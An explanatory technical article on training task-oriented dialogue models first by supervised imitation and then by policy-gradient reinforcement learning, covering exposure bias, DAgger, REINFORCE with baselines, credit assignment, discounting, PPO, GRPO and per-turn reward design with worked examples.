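# Fine-tuning supervised dialogue models with policy-gradient reinforcement learning

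## A dialogue model trained by imitation, and why it gets a second stage

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to get something done, such as booking a table, changing a flight or placing a phone call. Many of these systems learn in two stages. In the supervised stage, a neural network learns to predict what people said or did at each point in recorded dialogues. In the reinforcement stage, the network holds its own conversations, and a training algorithm uses a score for each outcome to make successful conversations more likely. The algorithm is usually a policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected score. Researchers set this pattern between 2016 and 2019 with small recurrent networks, which read a conversation step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Many of today's language-model agents learn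 in the same two stages.

### A ticket booking and the basic terms

Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, give an example of such a conversation. A user wants tickets for the film *Zoolander 2* the next day. The system asks for the city and then the number of tickets, and the user answers Seattle, then two, and names a cinema. The system offers a showing at 9:25 pm, the user accepts, and the system says it has booked three tickets. The user thanks it. Every line is fluent and fits the one before it, but the booking is wrong because the user asked for two tickets.

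The system's slots are the pieces of information it must collect before it can act, here the film, city, cinema, date, time and number of tickets. An utterance's dialogue act is its function, regardless of wording. For example, "How many tickets do you need?" is a request for the ticket-number slot. Many systems of the 2010s chose only a dialogue act, or a ready-made sentence with blanks, and left the wording to a template. A language model instead produces its reply one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time.

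Either way, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what to say or do next, given the conversation so far. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, where $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is a possible next action (a dialogue act or a token) and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The likelihood of a recorded dialogue is the probability the policy assigns to the actions in it.

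A reward is a number that measures how well a conversation went. In *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, Williams and Zweig (2016) built a system that places calls to people in a company directory. The reward is 1 if the system completes the task and 0 otherwise. Practising on real people is slow and expensive, so the model mostly trains with a simulated user, a program that plays the customer. Gao and colleagues describe a common design in which this program draws a goal at random, such as three tickets for a certain film tomorrow, and pursues it without showing it to the system in advance. In recent work a language model often plays the customer, and *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks give it the full task at the start.

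### What the supervised loss measures

In the supervised stage, an optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the recorded clerk did at step $t$, and $h_t$ is everything that came before, including the customer's words. The loss does not score the model's predictions of the customer's words. It is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to every recorded action, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the same expression for text in general, word by word. Since the word probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, a smaller loss means a higher likelihood of the recording.

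Imitation is an efficient way to learn because each recorded step supplies a right answer, so a single dialogue gives dozens of small corrections. It also doesn't require anyone to define a good conversation.

But the loss does not depend on whether the conversation succeeds. Suppose the clerk in the recording closed with "Okay, I was able to book 2 tickets", and the model gives "Okay" and "2" a probability of 0.4 each. It gives "Okay" only 0.4 because clerks open their sentences in many ways, and "2" only 0.4 because it has failed to track the number of tickets. Each word adds $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ to the loss, even though replacing "Okay" with "Sure" would do no harm and a wrong number may cost the customer the price of a ticket. A model can therefore lower the loss by giving "Okay" a higher probability, without getting better at predicting the number.

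A model can also be right at most steps and still get many whole conversations wrong. Williams and Zweig wrote 21 example dialogues, trained their network on 20 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the 21. The network chose the right action in over 90% of turns but got only about half of the dialogues entirely right. This is roughly what we would expect from 90% accuracy per turn, since the dialogues averaged seven turns and 0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48.

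### What imitation copies

A model that minimises this loss copies the habits of the people in the recordings, in about the same proportions. If a third of the clerks never check the number of tickets, the model learns to skip the check about a third of the time, and $L$ doesn't distinguish this habit from a good one.

Real collections are mixed in this way. Fatemi, El Asri and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Networks with Two-Stage Training for Dialogue Systems*, had an expert grade 2,118 restaurant-search dialogues from a public collection on a scale from 0 to 3. Only 706 got the top grade. The restaurant's side of these dialogues was an automatic system, so a model trained on them would learn a machine's habits. Supervised training on all 2,118 dialogues still prepared the model for the reinforcement stage about as well as training on the best 706. Fatemi and colleagues observe that many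 individual actions in the poor dialogues were still right at that point in the conversation.

A policy trained by imitation can even outscore the average of the systems it imitates. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) trained a policy to mimic eight automatic flight-booking systems, using their dialogues with people from the COMMUNICATOR corpus. Each dialogue earned 25 points for each of four slots that the system filled and 25 more for each that it confirmed, less one point for every action it took, for a maximum of 197. The imitating policy scored 138.3 with simulated users. The eight original systems averaged 103.6 on their own dialogues, or 127.1 when those dialogues were cut off at the first flight offer, where the learned policy always stopped. Henderson and colleagues explain the result as a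 majority vote. The policy tends to do what most of the eight systems would do, so it tends not to copy a mistake that only one of them makes.

Imitation still keeps any mistake that most of the imitated systems share. On the cut-off measure, the best single system scored 148.9, higher than its imitator, although Henderson and colleagues think its better speech recogniser could account for that. So it is slightly unfair to say that imitation copies the average. Gao and colleagues make a more serious complaint, that supervised learning gives the system no way to try out a policy that might be better than the experts'. In *PACT*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about current language-model agents, that training on expert transcripts can tie a model too closely to fixed sequences of steps.

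### Mistakes that compound

During supervised training, the history $h_t$ always comes from recorded human dialogue, but in use it contains the model's own earlier output. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias.

In the ticket booking, the recorded clerks who heard "two" went on to talk about two tickets. Few recordings, if any, show a clerk who wrote down three, quoted a price for three and then had to deal with a puzzled customer. A model that makes this mistake is therefore in a conversation unlike those it trained on, where it is more likely to make another. Training on good clerks can make this problem worse, because they seldom make mistakes and so leave few examples of how to recover from them.

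Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step as long as the history looks like an expert's, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon$. If one mistake instead makes every later step wrong too, a mistake at any of the $T$ steps can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected total can grow with the square of the length, up to a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$. For a dialogue of 15 turns and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of mistakes is 0.15 in the first case and at most 2.25 in the second. In some problems the growth is quadratic, but mistakes often accumulate more slowly in conversation, because a customer who hears the wrong number of tickets can object.

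Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, give an idea of the size of the effect in dialogue. Their system books cinema tickets, and at each turn it tracks what the user wants in five slots. On a fixed test set, its accuracy ranged from 91.86% for the film to 99.31% for the date, and it got all five slots right 84.57% of the time. When the same model held live conversations with a simulated user, this joint accuracy fell to 50.51%.

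Compounding explains only part of that drop, because the simulated user in the live test also drew on an enlarged set of phrasings, many of which the model had never seen. The experiment does not separate the two causes. The corpus was also somewhat artificial, since a rule-based agent and a simulated user produced the dialogues and people then reworded the utterances. Still, the figures show that a model's score on fixed recordings can be a very poor guide to its performance once its own replies shape the conversation.

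### Correction by a teacher

One remedy is to collect the missing examples from the situations the model's own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues turned this into a general procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current model acts, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation that arises. The new pairs join the old training data, supervised training on the whole collection produces the next model, and the cycle repeats. Under certain assumptions, the procedure yields a policy whose expected mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that an expert who took over after a single mistake could recover with a limited number of further ones.

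Liu and colleagues applied this to their booking system. The model talked to the user, the user corrected the model's record of the goal after every turn, and the corrected dialogues were added to the training set. After 500 of these dialogues, joint accuracy in live conversation had risen from 50.51% to 67.47%. This is a large gain for so little data, since the original training set had 100,000 dialogues, but it recovers only half of the lost accuracy. The users were also simulated, so the result doesn't reflect the mistakes or fatigue of a human teacher.

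Ranzato and colleagues discuss a method that feeds the model some of its own words during training but keeps the recorded sentence as the target. If the recorded sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the method trains it to say "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the recorded sentence. Once the model has departed from the recorded sentence, that sentence no longer provides the right next word, so a teacher is still needed to supply it.

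The main drawback of correction is that it needs an expert's judgement at every turn. A reward needs only one judgement at the end of the dialogue, which can come from an ordinary user or a check of the booking database. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the two, training first on a limited number of corrected dialogues and then with reinforcement learning. Correction also leaves two of the earlier problems unsolved. The corrected model still minimises a loss summed over single steps, in which a wrong ticket number counts for no more than an unexpected "Okay", and it is still trained to match whatever the teacher would have done.

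### Why reward alone is not enough

In principle, reinforcement learning addresses all of these problems. The reward depends on the outcome, the model practises in situations that its own behaviour creates, and it can find strategies that appear in no recorded dialogue.

A model with random parameters struggles to find a first success, because it produces nonsense and a reward can strengthen only what the model tries. For systems that produce words, Ranzato and colleagues put the number of possible sentences between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$, assuming a vocabulary of about $10^4$ words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, and a booking takes several sentences in a row. As long as every attempt fails, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from.

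Choosing among dialogue acts instead of words makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. The flight-booking policies of Henderson and colleagues choose among 74 actions, but they base each choice on a description of the conversation that can take over $10^{386}$ different values. A random policy scored −66 on the researchers' scale, while the best learned policy scored about 140. The researchers conclude that exploration must at least start from a policy already known to be good.

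Reinforcement learning from a random start does worse when the system has more to learn. When Liu and colleagues left out the supervised stage, success was still very low after 10,000 simulated dialogues, which they attributed to the network having to learn to understand the user and choose actions at the same time. Williams and Zweig's phone-call system had only 14 action templates, plus hand-written code that blocked impossible moves. Reinforcement alone worked there in some runs, but in others 10,000 dialogues were not enough to discover certain sequences of actions. Supervised training on a handful of examples made learning faster and more consistent across runs. Fatemi and colleagues' system, which had 11 actions and an understanding component already in place, reached a good policy in about 6,000 dialogues from a random start, and in about 3,000 when it was first trained on recorded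 dialogues. The supervised stage therefore saves time even when a system has few actions to choose from, and it is close to indispensable for a model that writes its own sentences.

Collecting rewards from old recordings, without any new conversations, does not avoid the difficulty. When Henderson and colleagues did this, the policy that followed the estimated rewards alone scored 34.9. It tended to start a booking with actions that belong at the end, perhaps because in the recordings those actions occur only in dialogues that have gone well. It also kept asking for information that the user had already given. The recordings contained none of these combinations of situation and action, so the reward estimates for them were worthless.

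A large language model no longer starts from random parameters, because it has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text. This weakens, but does not eliminate, the argument that supervised training must come first because the search is so large. *ImagineAgent* (2026), which concerns a model that uses software tools to answer questions about images, reports that under reinforcement learning alone the model called its tools less and less often, so supervised training was added as a first stage. Du and colleagues list sparse rewards and weak credit assignment, the difficulty of telling which step earned the reward, as persistent problems in reinforcement learning for agents that work over several turns.

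### The two-stage recipe and where it came from

Developers first collect dialogues and train the network on them with the loss $L$ until it imitates them passably. They then have it converse with a training partner, which may be a simulated user, a copy of the model or a person. The network samples actions from its own policy, so it sometimes takes unusual ones. At the end of each conversation it receives a reward. A policy-gradient method, of which REINFORCE is the simplest, then raises the probability of the actions in conversations that went better than usual and lowers it in those that went worse. This repeats for thousands of conversations. Some developers add a round of expert correction between imitation training and reinforcement learning.

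The idea of joining imitation to reward in dialogue is older than the neural systems. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, proposed a first version, and their 2008 article gives the developed form. Their method was not a policy gradient, and its training involved no new conversations. It learned two quantities from the fixed corpus and multiplied them:

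$$Q_{\text{hybrid}}(s,a) = S(s,a)\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - u\bigr)$$

$S(s,a)$ is the imitation part: the probability that one of the recorded systems would take action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the reward still to come after that action, and $u$ is a low value that the method assumes for situations missing from the data. The policy picks the action with the highest product, so an action needs both a high estimated reward and a high probability of being taken by the recorded systems. In the 2005 experiments, the reward part made results slightly worse, which Henderson and colleagues later attributed to less accurate annotation of the corpus. In 2008, the hybrid scored 140.3 against 138.3 for imitation alone, a small but statistically significant difference.

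Williams and Zweig combined the two stages in a single neural network, which can switch from imitation to reward because only the gradient calculation changes. They compare their design to training a new call-centre employee, who first listens to good calls, then takes calls while a teacher listens and corrects, and finally improves alone. They also required the network to keep reproducing their example dialogues. After every reinforcement step, their program checked whether it still did, and if not, resumed supervised training until it did. Henderson and colleagues, whose corpus came from many systems of uneven quality, had only penalised departures from it.

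The other precedent for the recipe was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by policy gradient in games against earlier versions of itself. Fatemi and colleagues cite AlphaGo as the pattern for their own two-stage training. They used an actor-critic method, which is a policy-gradient method that uses a second network to estimate how well the conversation is going.

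The language-model agents of 2026 are trained in the same order. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, took two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, gave them supervised training on recorded customer-service interactions, and then used reinforcement learning in conversations with another language model playing the customer. The reward was 1 if the database ended up in the right state and 0 otherwise. As in the supervised loss, the customer's words are part of the agent's context, but the agent is not trained to produce them. *MIMESIS* (2026) does the same. *TRACER* (2026) instead applies the two stages to the simulated customer, training it first on human dialogues and then in live exchanges, so that it learns in contexts that its own replies have produced.

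Zhao and colleagues found that the supervised stage alone barely helped the smaller model and slightly harmed the larger one, which they attribute to habits that suit the training dialogues but transfer poorly to other domains. Averaged over nine customer-service test sets, the smaller model completed 22.2% of tasks before any of this training, 22.7% after the supervised stage and 34.7% after reinforcement on the final outcome. The larger model went from 26.6% to 25.4% to 42.5%. The supervised stage may still have prepared the models for reinforcement learning. Every reinforcement run started from the supervised version, so the comparison does not show how much the original models would have improved with the same reinforcement learning alone.

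## How a policy gradient changes the model

At the end of a practice conversation, the training program has a single number, such as 1 for a correct booking and 0 for a wrong one, and must turn it into a change in every parameter of the network. Nobody supplies the right action at each turn, as a recorded clerk or a teacher would. REINFORCE gets by without one, and the reason takes only a few lines of calculus. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method its name and proved that its average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward. (This is Ronald Williams, not the Jason Williams who built the phone-call system with Zweig.)

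### The gradient of the expected reward

Write $\tau$ for a whole conversation and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The quantity to raise is the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau),$$

where the sum runs over every possible conversation and $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the model and its partner produce it. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $J$ is the success rate.

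The model and the partner take turns, so the probability of a conversation is a product:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(h_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; q(u_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(h_1)$ is the probability of the opening, $a_t$ is the model's action at step $t$, and $q$ is the probability that the partner, or a database the model has queried, responds with $u_t$. When each action is a single word, the partner replies only once the utterance is complete, so $q$ equals 1 at every step that does not complete an utterance.

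Changing $\theta$ changes how probable each conversation is but not the reward it would earn, so the gradient is $\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$. There are far too many conversations to add up, and this sum is not an average that a program could estimate from a sample. The log-derivative step turns it into one. Since $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, we can replace $\nabla P$ with $P\,\nabla \log P$:

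$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\bigr]$$

This is an average over the conversations the current model has. A program can estimate it by running a few dozen of them.

The logarithm also splits the product into a sum of three parts: the opening, the model's actions and the partner's replies. Only the model's actions depend on $\theta$, so the gradients of the other two parts are zero and the partner's words drop out:

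$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr]$$

The program therefore needs no model of how the partner chooses its replies, so the partner can be a person or non-differentiable software. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable either, and can come from a database check. The partner still affects learning, because its replies determine which situations the model encounters and which conversations succeed. The partner's terms also drop out of the gradient when the partner is a frozen copy of the model, like the earlier versions that AlphaGo played against, but they would stay if it were a live copy with the same parameters.

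### Imitation with a weight on it

In the supervised stage, a step that lowers the loss $L$ moves the parameters along $\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where the actions are those of the recorded clerk. REINFORCE uses the same sum, but the actions are the model's own and the reward multiplies the whole. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the result as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward". In practice the weight is the reward minus a baseline $b$, a reference value such as the recent average reward:

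$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the parameters move. Williams and Zweig trained their phone-call system with this rule.

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE is supervised training on the model's own successful conversations, because failures have weight zero. With a baseline of 0.6, a success has weight 0.4 and a failure has weight −0.6, so training also makes the actions in failed conversations less likely. The supervised loss has no equivalent, because it treats every recorded action as correct.

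The two stages also differ in whether they can reuse data. In supervised training, developers can train on the same recorded dialogues many times. The REINFORCE gradient is an average over conversations with the current policy. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the program has to collect new conversations before the next one. The Stanford slides present this as a main drawback of the method.

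### The training loop

1. Start from the supervised model and set $b$ to a rough guess of its average reward.
2. Draw a task at random and give the user's side of it to the training partner.
3. Let the two converse. At each step, draw the model's action at random from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$ and store the history and the action.
4. When the conversation ends, compute its reward $R$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there is a batch of conversations.
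6. For each conversation, compute the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of the model's actions and multiply it by $R - b$. Average over the batch.
7. Add $\alpha$ times this average to the parameters.
8. Update $b$ with the new rewards, discard the conversations and return to step 2.

Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, ran this loop on a guessing game in batches of 64. Their model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an object in a picture, a second network answers them, and a third makes the final guess. They first trained all three on games played by humans, then froze the answering and guessing networks. Williams and Zweig updated their model after every dialogue and estimated the baseline from the last 100 dialogues.

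The random draw in step 3 is essential because a model that always took its most probable action would never try others that might work better. Williams and Zweig's system draws at random only while it is learning and otherwise takes the most probable action. Their hand-written rules set the probability of impossible moves to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they added a small constant to every probability before each update.

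### One decision, worked through

Suppose a user asks for cinema tickets without naming a day. The supervised model asks for the date with probability 0.6, and those conversations succeed with probability 0.8. It immediately books for today with probability 0.4, and those conversations succeed with probability 0.3. The expected success rate is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$.

A network computes a score, called a logit, for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference $z$ between the logits matters, and the probability of asking is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to $z \approx 0.405$. In this example, $z$ is the only parameter. Expected success is $0.3 + 0.5p$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p) = 0.24$, so the gradient of expected success is $0.5 \times 0.24 = 0.12$. One update with a step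 size of 1 raises $z$ to 0.525 and the probability of asking to about 0.63. Expected success rises from 0.60 to 0.614.

The training program has no access to the figures 0.8 and 0.3. It sees only conversations, and each one gives a rough estimate of the gradient. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p = 0.4$ if the model asked and $-p = -0.6$ if it booked at once. Multiplying by $R - b$ gives four possible updates, where a positive number makes asking more likely:

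| The model | The booking is | Probability | Update with $b = 0$ | Update with $b = 0.60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks for the date | right | 0.48 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| asks for the date | wrong | 0.12 | 0 | −0.24 |
| books at once | right | 0.12 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| books at once | wrong | 0.28 | 0 | +0.36 |

The probability-weighted average of each column is 0.12, but the update from an individual conversation can be badly misleading. Without a baseline, the lucky guess produces the largest update, and that update is in the wrong direction.

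Learning also slows down as the policy becomes more certain. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, it takes 23 steps to raise the probability of asking from 0.6 to 0.9, by which point the gradient has fallen to 0.045. Learning is also slow when the probability is very low. If the supervised model had asked for the date only 1% of the time, the gradient would have been about 0.005, even though asking is just as good a choice. A policy gradient is therefore much better at strengthening behavior the supervised model already shows fairly often than behavior it hardly ever shows.

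### What the baseline does

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, whatever the parameters are:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\bigr] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Multiplying by $b$ still gives zero, as long as $b$ does not depend on the action the model sampled. Williams makes this independence a condition of the theorem.

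The baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. In the booking example, the variance of a single estimate is 0.106 without a baseline and 0.048 with a baseline of 0.60, the average reward. To reduce the standard error to half the size of the gradient, the program would need about 30 conversations per step without the baseline and about 14 with it. A baseline of 0.50 would lower the variance slightly further, to 0.046, but the difference is hardly worth pursuing. Williams's theory offers no way to choose among baselines, though in experiments an adaptive baseline often made learning much faster.

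Some designers let the baseline depend on the situation. Strub and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from the conversation so far, so a success counts for less when the network had already predicted a high reward.

Noise can slow learning, and it can also make the policy settle permanently on the worse action. Williams discusses this in a case similar to the booking example, with two actions, rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. The average update always favours the better action, but an unlucky run of conversations can make that action so rare that the model stops trying it, and then no further reward can make it more likely. Williams conjectured that other REINFORCE algorithms behave similarly, with a probability of failure that is usually small and depends on the baseline.

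### One score for every word

The factor $R - b$ is the same for every action in the conversation. In the *Zoolander 2* booking, the mistake was the word "three", but a reward of 0 also lowers the probability of the question about the city, the offer of the 9:25 showing and the closing courtesies. Williams described REINFORCE as assigning credit by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and found the version for whole episodes especially slow.

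The policy gradient works because errors in assigning credit to individual parts of a conversation cancel out over many conversations. In a booking task, for example, the model asks about the city in both successful and failed bookings, so the increases and decreases in that question's probability balance. Saying "three" when the user asked for two occurs almost only in failed bookings, so training makes it less likely.

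Updates to choices that don't affect the outcome cancel out only over many conversations. Suppose the booking example also includes a choice between two greetings, each with probability 0.5 and no effect on the outcome. Under the baseline of 0.60, each success moves the logit difference between the greetings by 0.2 and each failure moves it by 0.3. For a given outcome, the direction depends only on which greeting the model used. The average movement is zero, but its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.048 for the decision that affects the outcome. A real conversation contains dozens of such irrelevant choices. They share parameters with the important ones, so the noise from the greeting disturbs what the model learns about the date.

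When rewards arrive during the conversation, an easy improvement is to weight each action only by the sum of the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. This makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end.

### Words or dialogue acts

The severity of the problem depends on what counts as an action. Williams and Zweig's model chose among 14 templates about seven times per dialogue, which allows roughly 100 million sequences. *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (Su, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) also uses 14 actions, in a telephone system for restaurant information. Strub and colleagues made every word an action. With a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words and up to eight questions of up to 12 words each, a game can involve 96 choices, which allows more than $10^{350}$ sequences. Their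 supervised model gives nearly all of these a negligible probability, which is why they say it is important to start from a supervised model.

Treating a whole utterance as one action gives the same gradient as treating each word as an action, provided that all the words share one weight, because the log-probability of an utterance is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. Using dialogue acts as the actions makes learning easier because there are fewer alternatives to try and irrelevant choices of wording don't add noise.

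Predefined dialogue acts also limit what the model can learn. A system with 14 acts can learn when to ask for the date, but it cannot learn to ask for the date and the number of tickets in one sentence unless a designer has provided an act for that. A model that chooses words instead of acts can learn both, but the reward then also changes its wording, which is how language drift starts. Some researchers therefore use latent actions, which are learned codes that each represent a kind of utterance.

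A large vocabulary was also why Strub and colleagues chose a policy gradient. The main alternative is to estimate the reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Su and colleagues point out that a slight change in these estimates can cause a large change in behaviour, because a different action may then have the highest estimate. A policy gradient changes the probabilities of actions gradually. But Su and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods have noisy estimates, need many conversations and tend to get stuck in solutions that are only locally the best.

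### Discounting

Many systems multiply a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives. Williams and Zweig set $\gamma$ to 0.95 so that their system would finish calls sooner. Their example dialogues range from four to eleven turns. If the reward comes with the last turn, the reward for success is multiplied by 0.86 in the shortest and 0.60 in the longest. Su and colleagues used a weaker discount, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, but also subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every turn.

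Discounting can train a model to stop making useful checks. Suppose a confirming question raises the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.94 but takes one extra turn. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, then with $\gamma = 0.95$ the expected return is $0.94 \times 0.95 = 0.893$ with the question and 0.90 without it. The policy gradient would therefore teach the model to skip the question.

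The right discount factor also depends on whether each action is a turn or a word. A factor of 0.95 per turn slightly favours shorter conversations, but the same factor per word would shrink a reward 100 words away to 0.6% of its value. Systems that choose one word at a time therefore need a factor much closer to 1, or no discounting. Conversations can stay short even without discounting. Strub and colleagues' model learned to stop after an average of 4.1 questions out of a possible eight, with no penalty for asking more. They suggest that further questions tended to confuse the network that made the guess.

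### What plain REINFORCE leaves out

Plain REINFORCE consists of the update rule above with a simple baseline. Most later methods add a learned critic, clipping or a KL penalty.

A critic is a second network that estimates the expected reward in each situation, so the program can judge an action before the conversation ends. In the booking example, an exact critic would estimate 0.6 before the decision, 0.8 after the model asks for the date and 0.3 after it books at once. The weight is then always $0.8 - 0.6 = +0.2$ on asking and $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$ on booking at once, however the conversation turns out. The average update is still 0.12, but the variance of the updates falls from 0.048 to 0.0024. Real critics are inexact, especially early in training, and their errors can push the policy in the wrong direction.

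Clipping lets the program learn from the same conversations more than once. When a conversation was produced by an older version of the policy, the program multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. These ratios multiply over a whole conversation, so a hundred ratios of just 1.05 give a product of more than 130. Su and colleagues, who learned from a pool of 1,000 past samples, clipped the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.0. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years a standard method for language models, applies the ratio to each word separately and removes the incentive to move it outside a narrow band around 1. If the band's upper limit is 1.2 and an action's old probability was 0.6, a good reward gives no incentive to raise that probability above 0.72.

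A KL penalty is a cost on how far the policy's probabilities move from those of the supervised model.

### Groups of conversations in place of a critic

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic for a large language model is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The critic is also hard to train when the only reward comes after the last word, because it has to make a good estimate at every earlier word. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), became a common way to train language-model agents in 2025 and 2026.

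GRPO has the model attempt the same task $G$ times and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The weight on attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every word in the attempt receives this same weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, the case that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the arithmetic is easy to follow. If six of eight conversations succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success has a weight of +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

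The group average adjusts for the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model completes 90% of easy bookings and 10% of hard ones. A running average over both would be about 0.5, so an ordinary failure on a hard booking would count heavily against the model's actions. With the group average of 0.1 as the baseline, that failure has little effect and a rare success has a large one.

Strictly, the group average violates Williams's condition, because it includes the reward of the attempt it is compared with. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$, a reduction of less than 2% for the $G = 64$ attempts per question in DeepSeek's experiments. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

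If all the attempts in a group have the same outcome, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With groups of four, this happens in about 16% of groups when the model succeeds 60% of the time, and in about 81% when it succeeds 95% of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per task than older methods, because an attempt's weight depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

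DeepSeek kept PPO's clipping and moved the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Some later work drops the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for a model that solves mathematics problems with tools. Both versions divide each attempt's contribution by its length, so a word in a failed 1,000-word answer loses a tenth as much probability as a word in a failed 100-word answer.

In dialogue, an attempt is a complete conversation. *MIMESIS* trains an agent against a frozen user simulator by sampling a group of conversations for the same task, turning their rewards into weights, and using those weights to update the agent. This suits simulators because they can repeat the same request for every conversation in the group. Real customers will not do that, so a system that learns from them needs another baseline, such as Williams and Zweig's running average.

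GRPO does not address credit assignment within a conversation. Apart from the effects of clipping, it gives a greeting the same weight as a wrong ticket number in the same conversation.

### Rewards for single turns

The obvious remedy is to reward individual turns. The Stanford slides recommend frequent, or dense, rewards for policy gradients in general, and DeepSeek tried a version of GRPO that scores every step of a mathematical solution. In conversation, however, someone has to decide how much reward a good turn should get.

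Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tried this with airline customer-service agents that look up and change reservations. Their first scheme looked sensible. A database action that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1.0, a partial match 0.5 to 0.99, a lookup 0.3 and any other change to the database 0.1, with small penalties for errors and repetitions. They normalised these rewards across the group at each turn and added the normalised reward for the final outcome. They then tested the agents on 50 new tasks, four times each:

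| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none of this reinforcement learning | 0 | 58.0% |
| outcome reward only, ordinary GRPO | 480 | 54.0% |
| outcome reward only, multi-turn GRPO | 60 | 68.0% |
| first scheme of per-turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| recalibrated per-turn rewards | not given | 69.5% |

The per-turn rewards did 14 points worse than the outcome reward alone under the same multi-turn method. To explain this, Modecrua and colleagues note that lookups were about equally common in successful and failed conversations, so they barely predicted success. After normalisation, the small positive reward for a lookup became a weight of only +0.05, while a failed outcome contributed about −0.87 to every turn. Lookups had an average weight of −0.65, so training discouraged them, although the agent needs them to do its job and the scheme was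 meant to encourage them.

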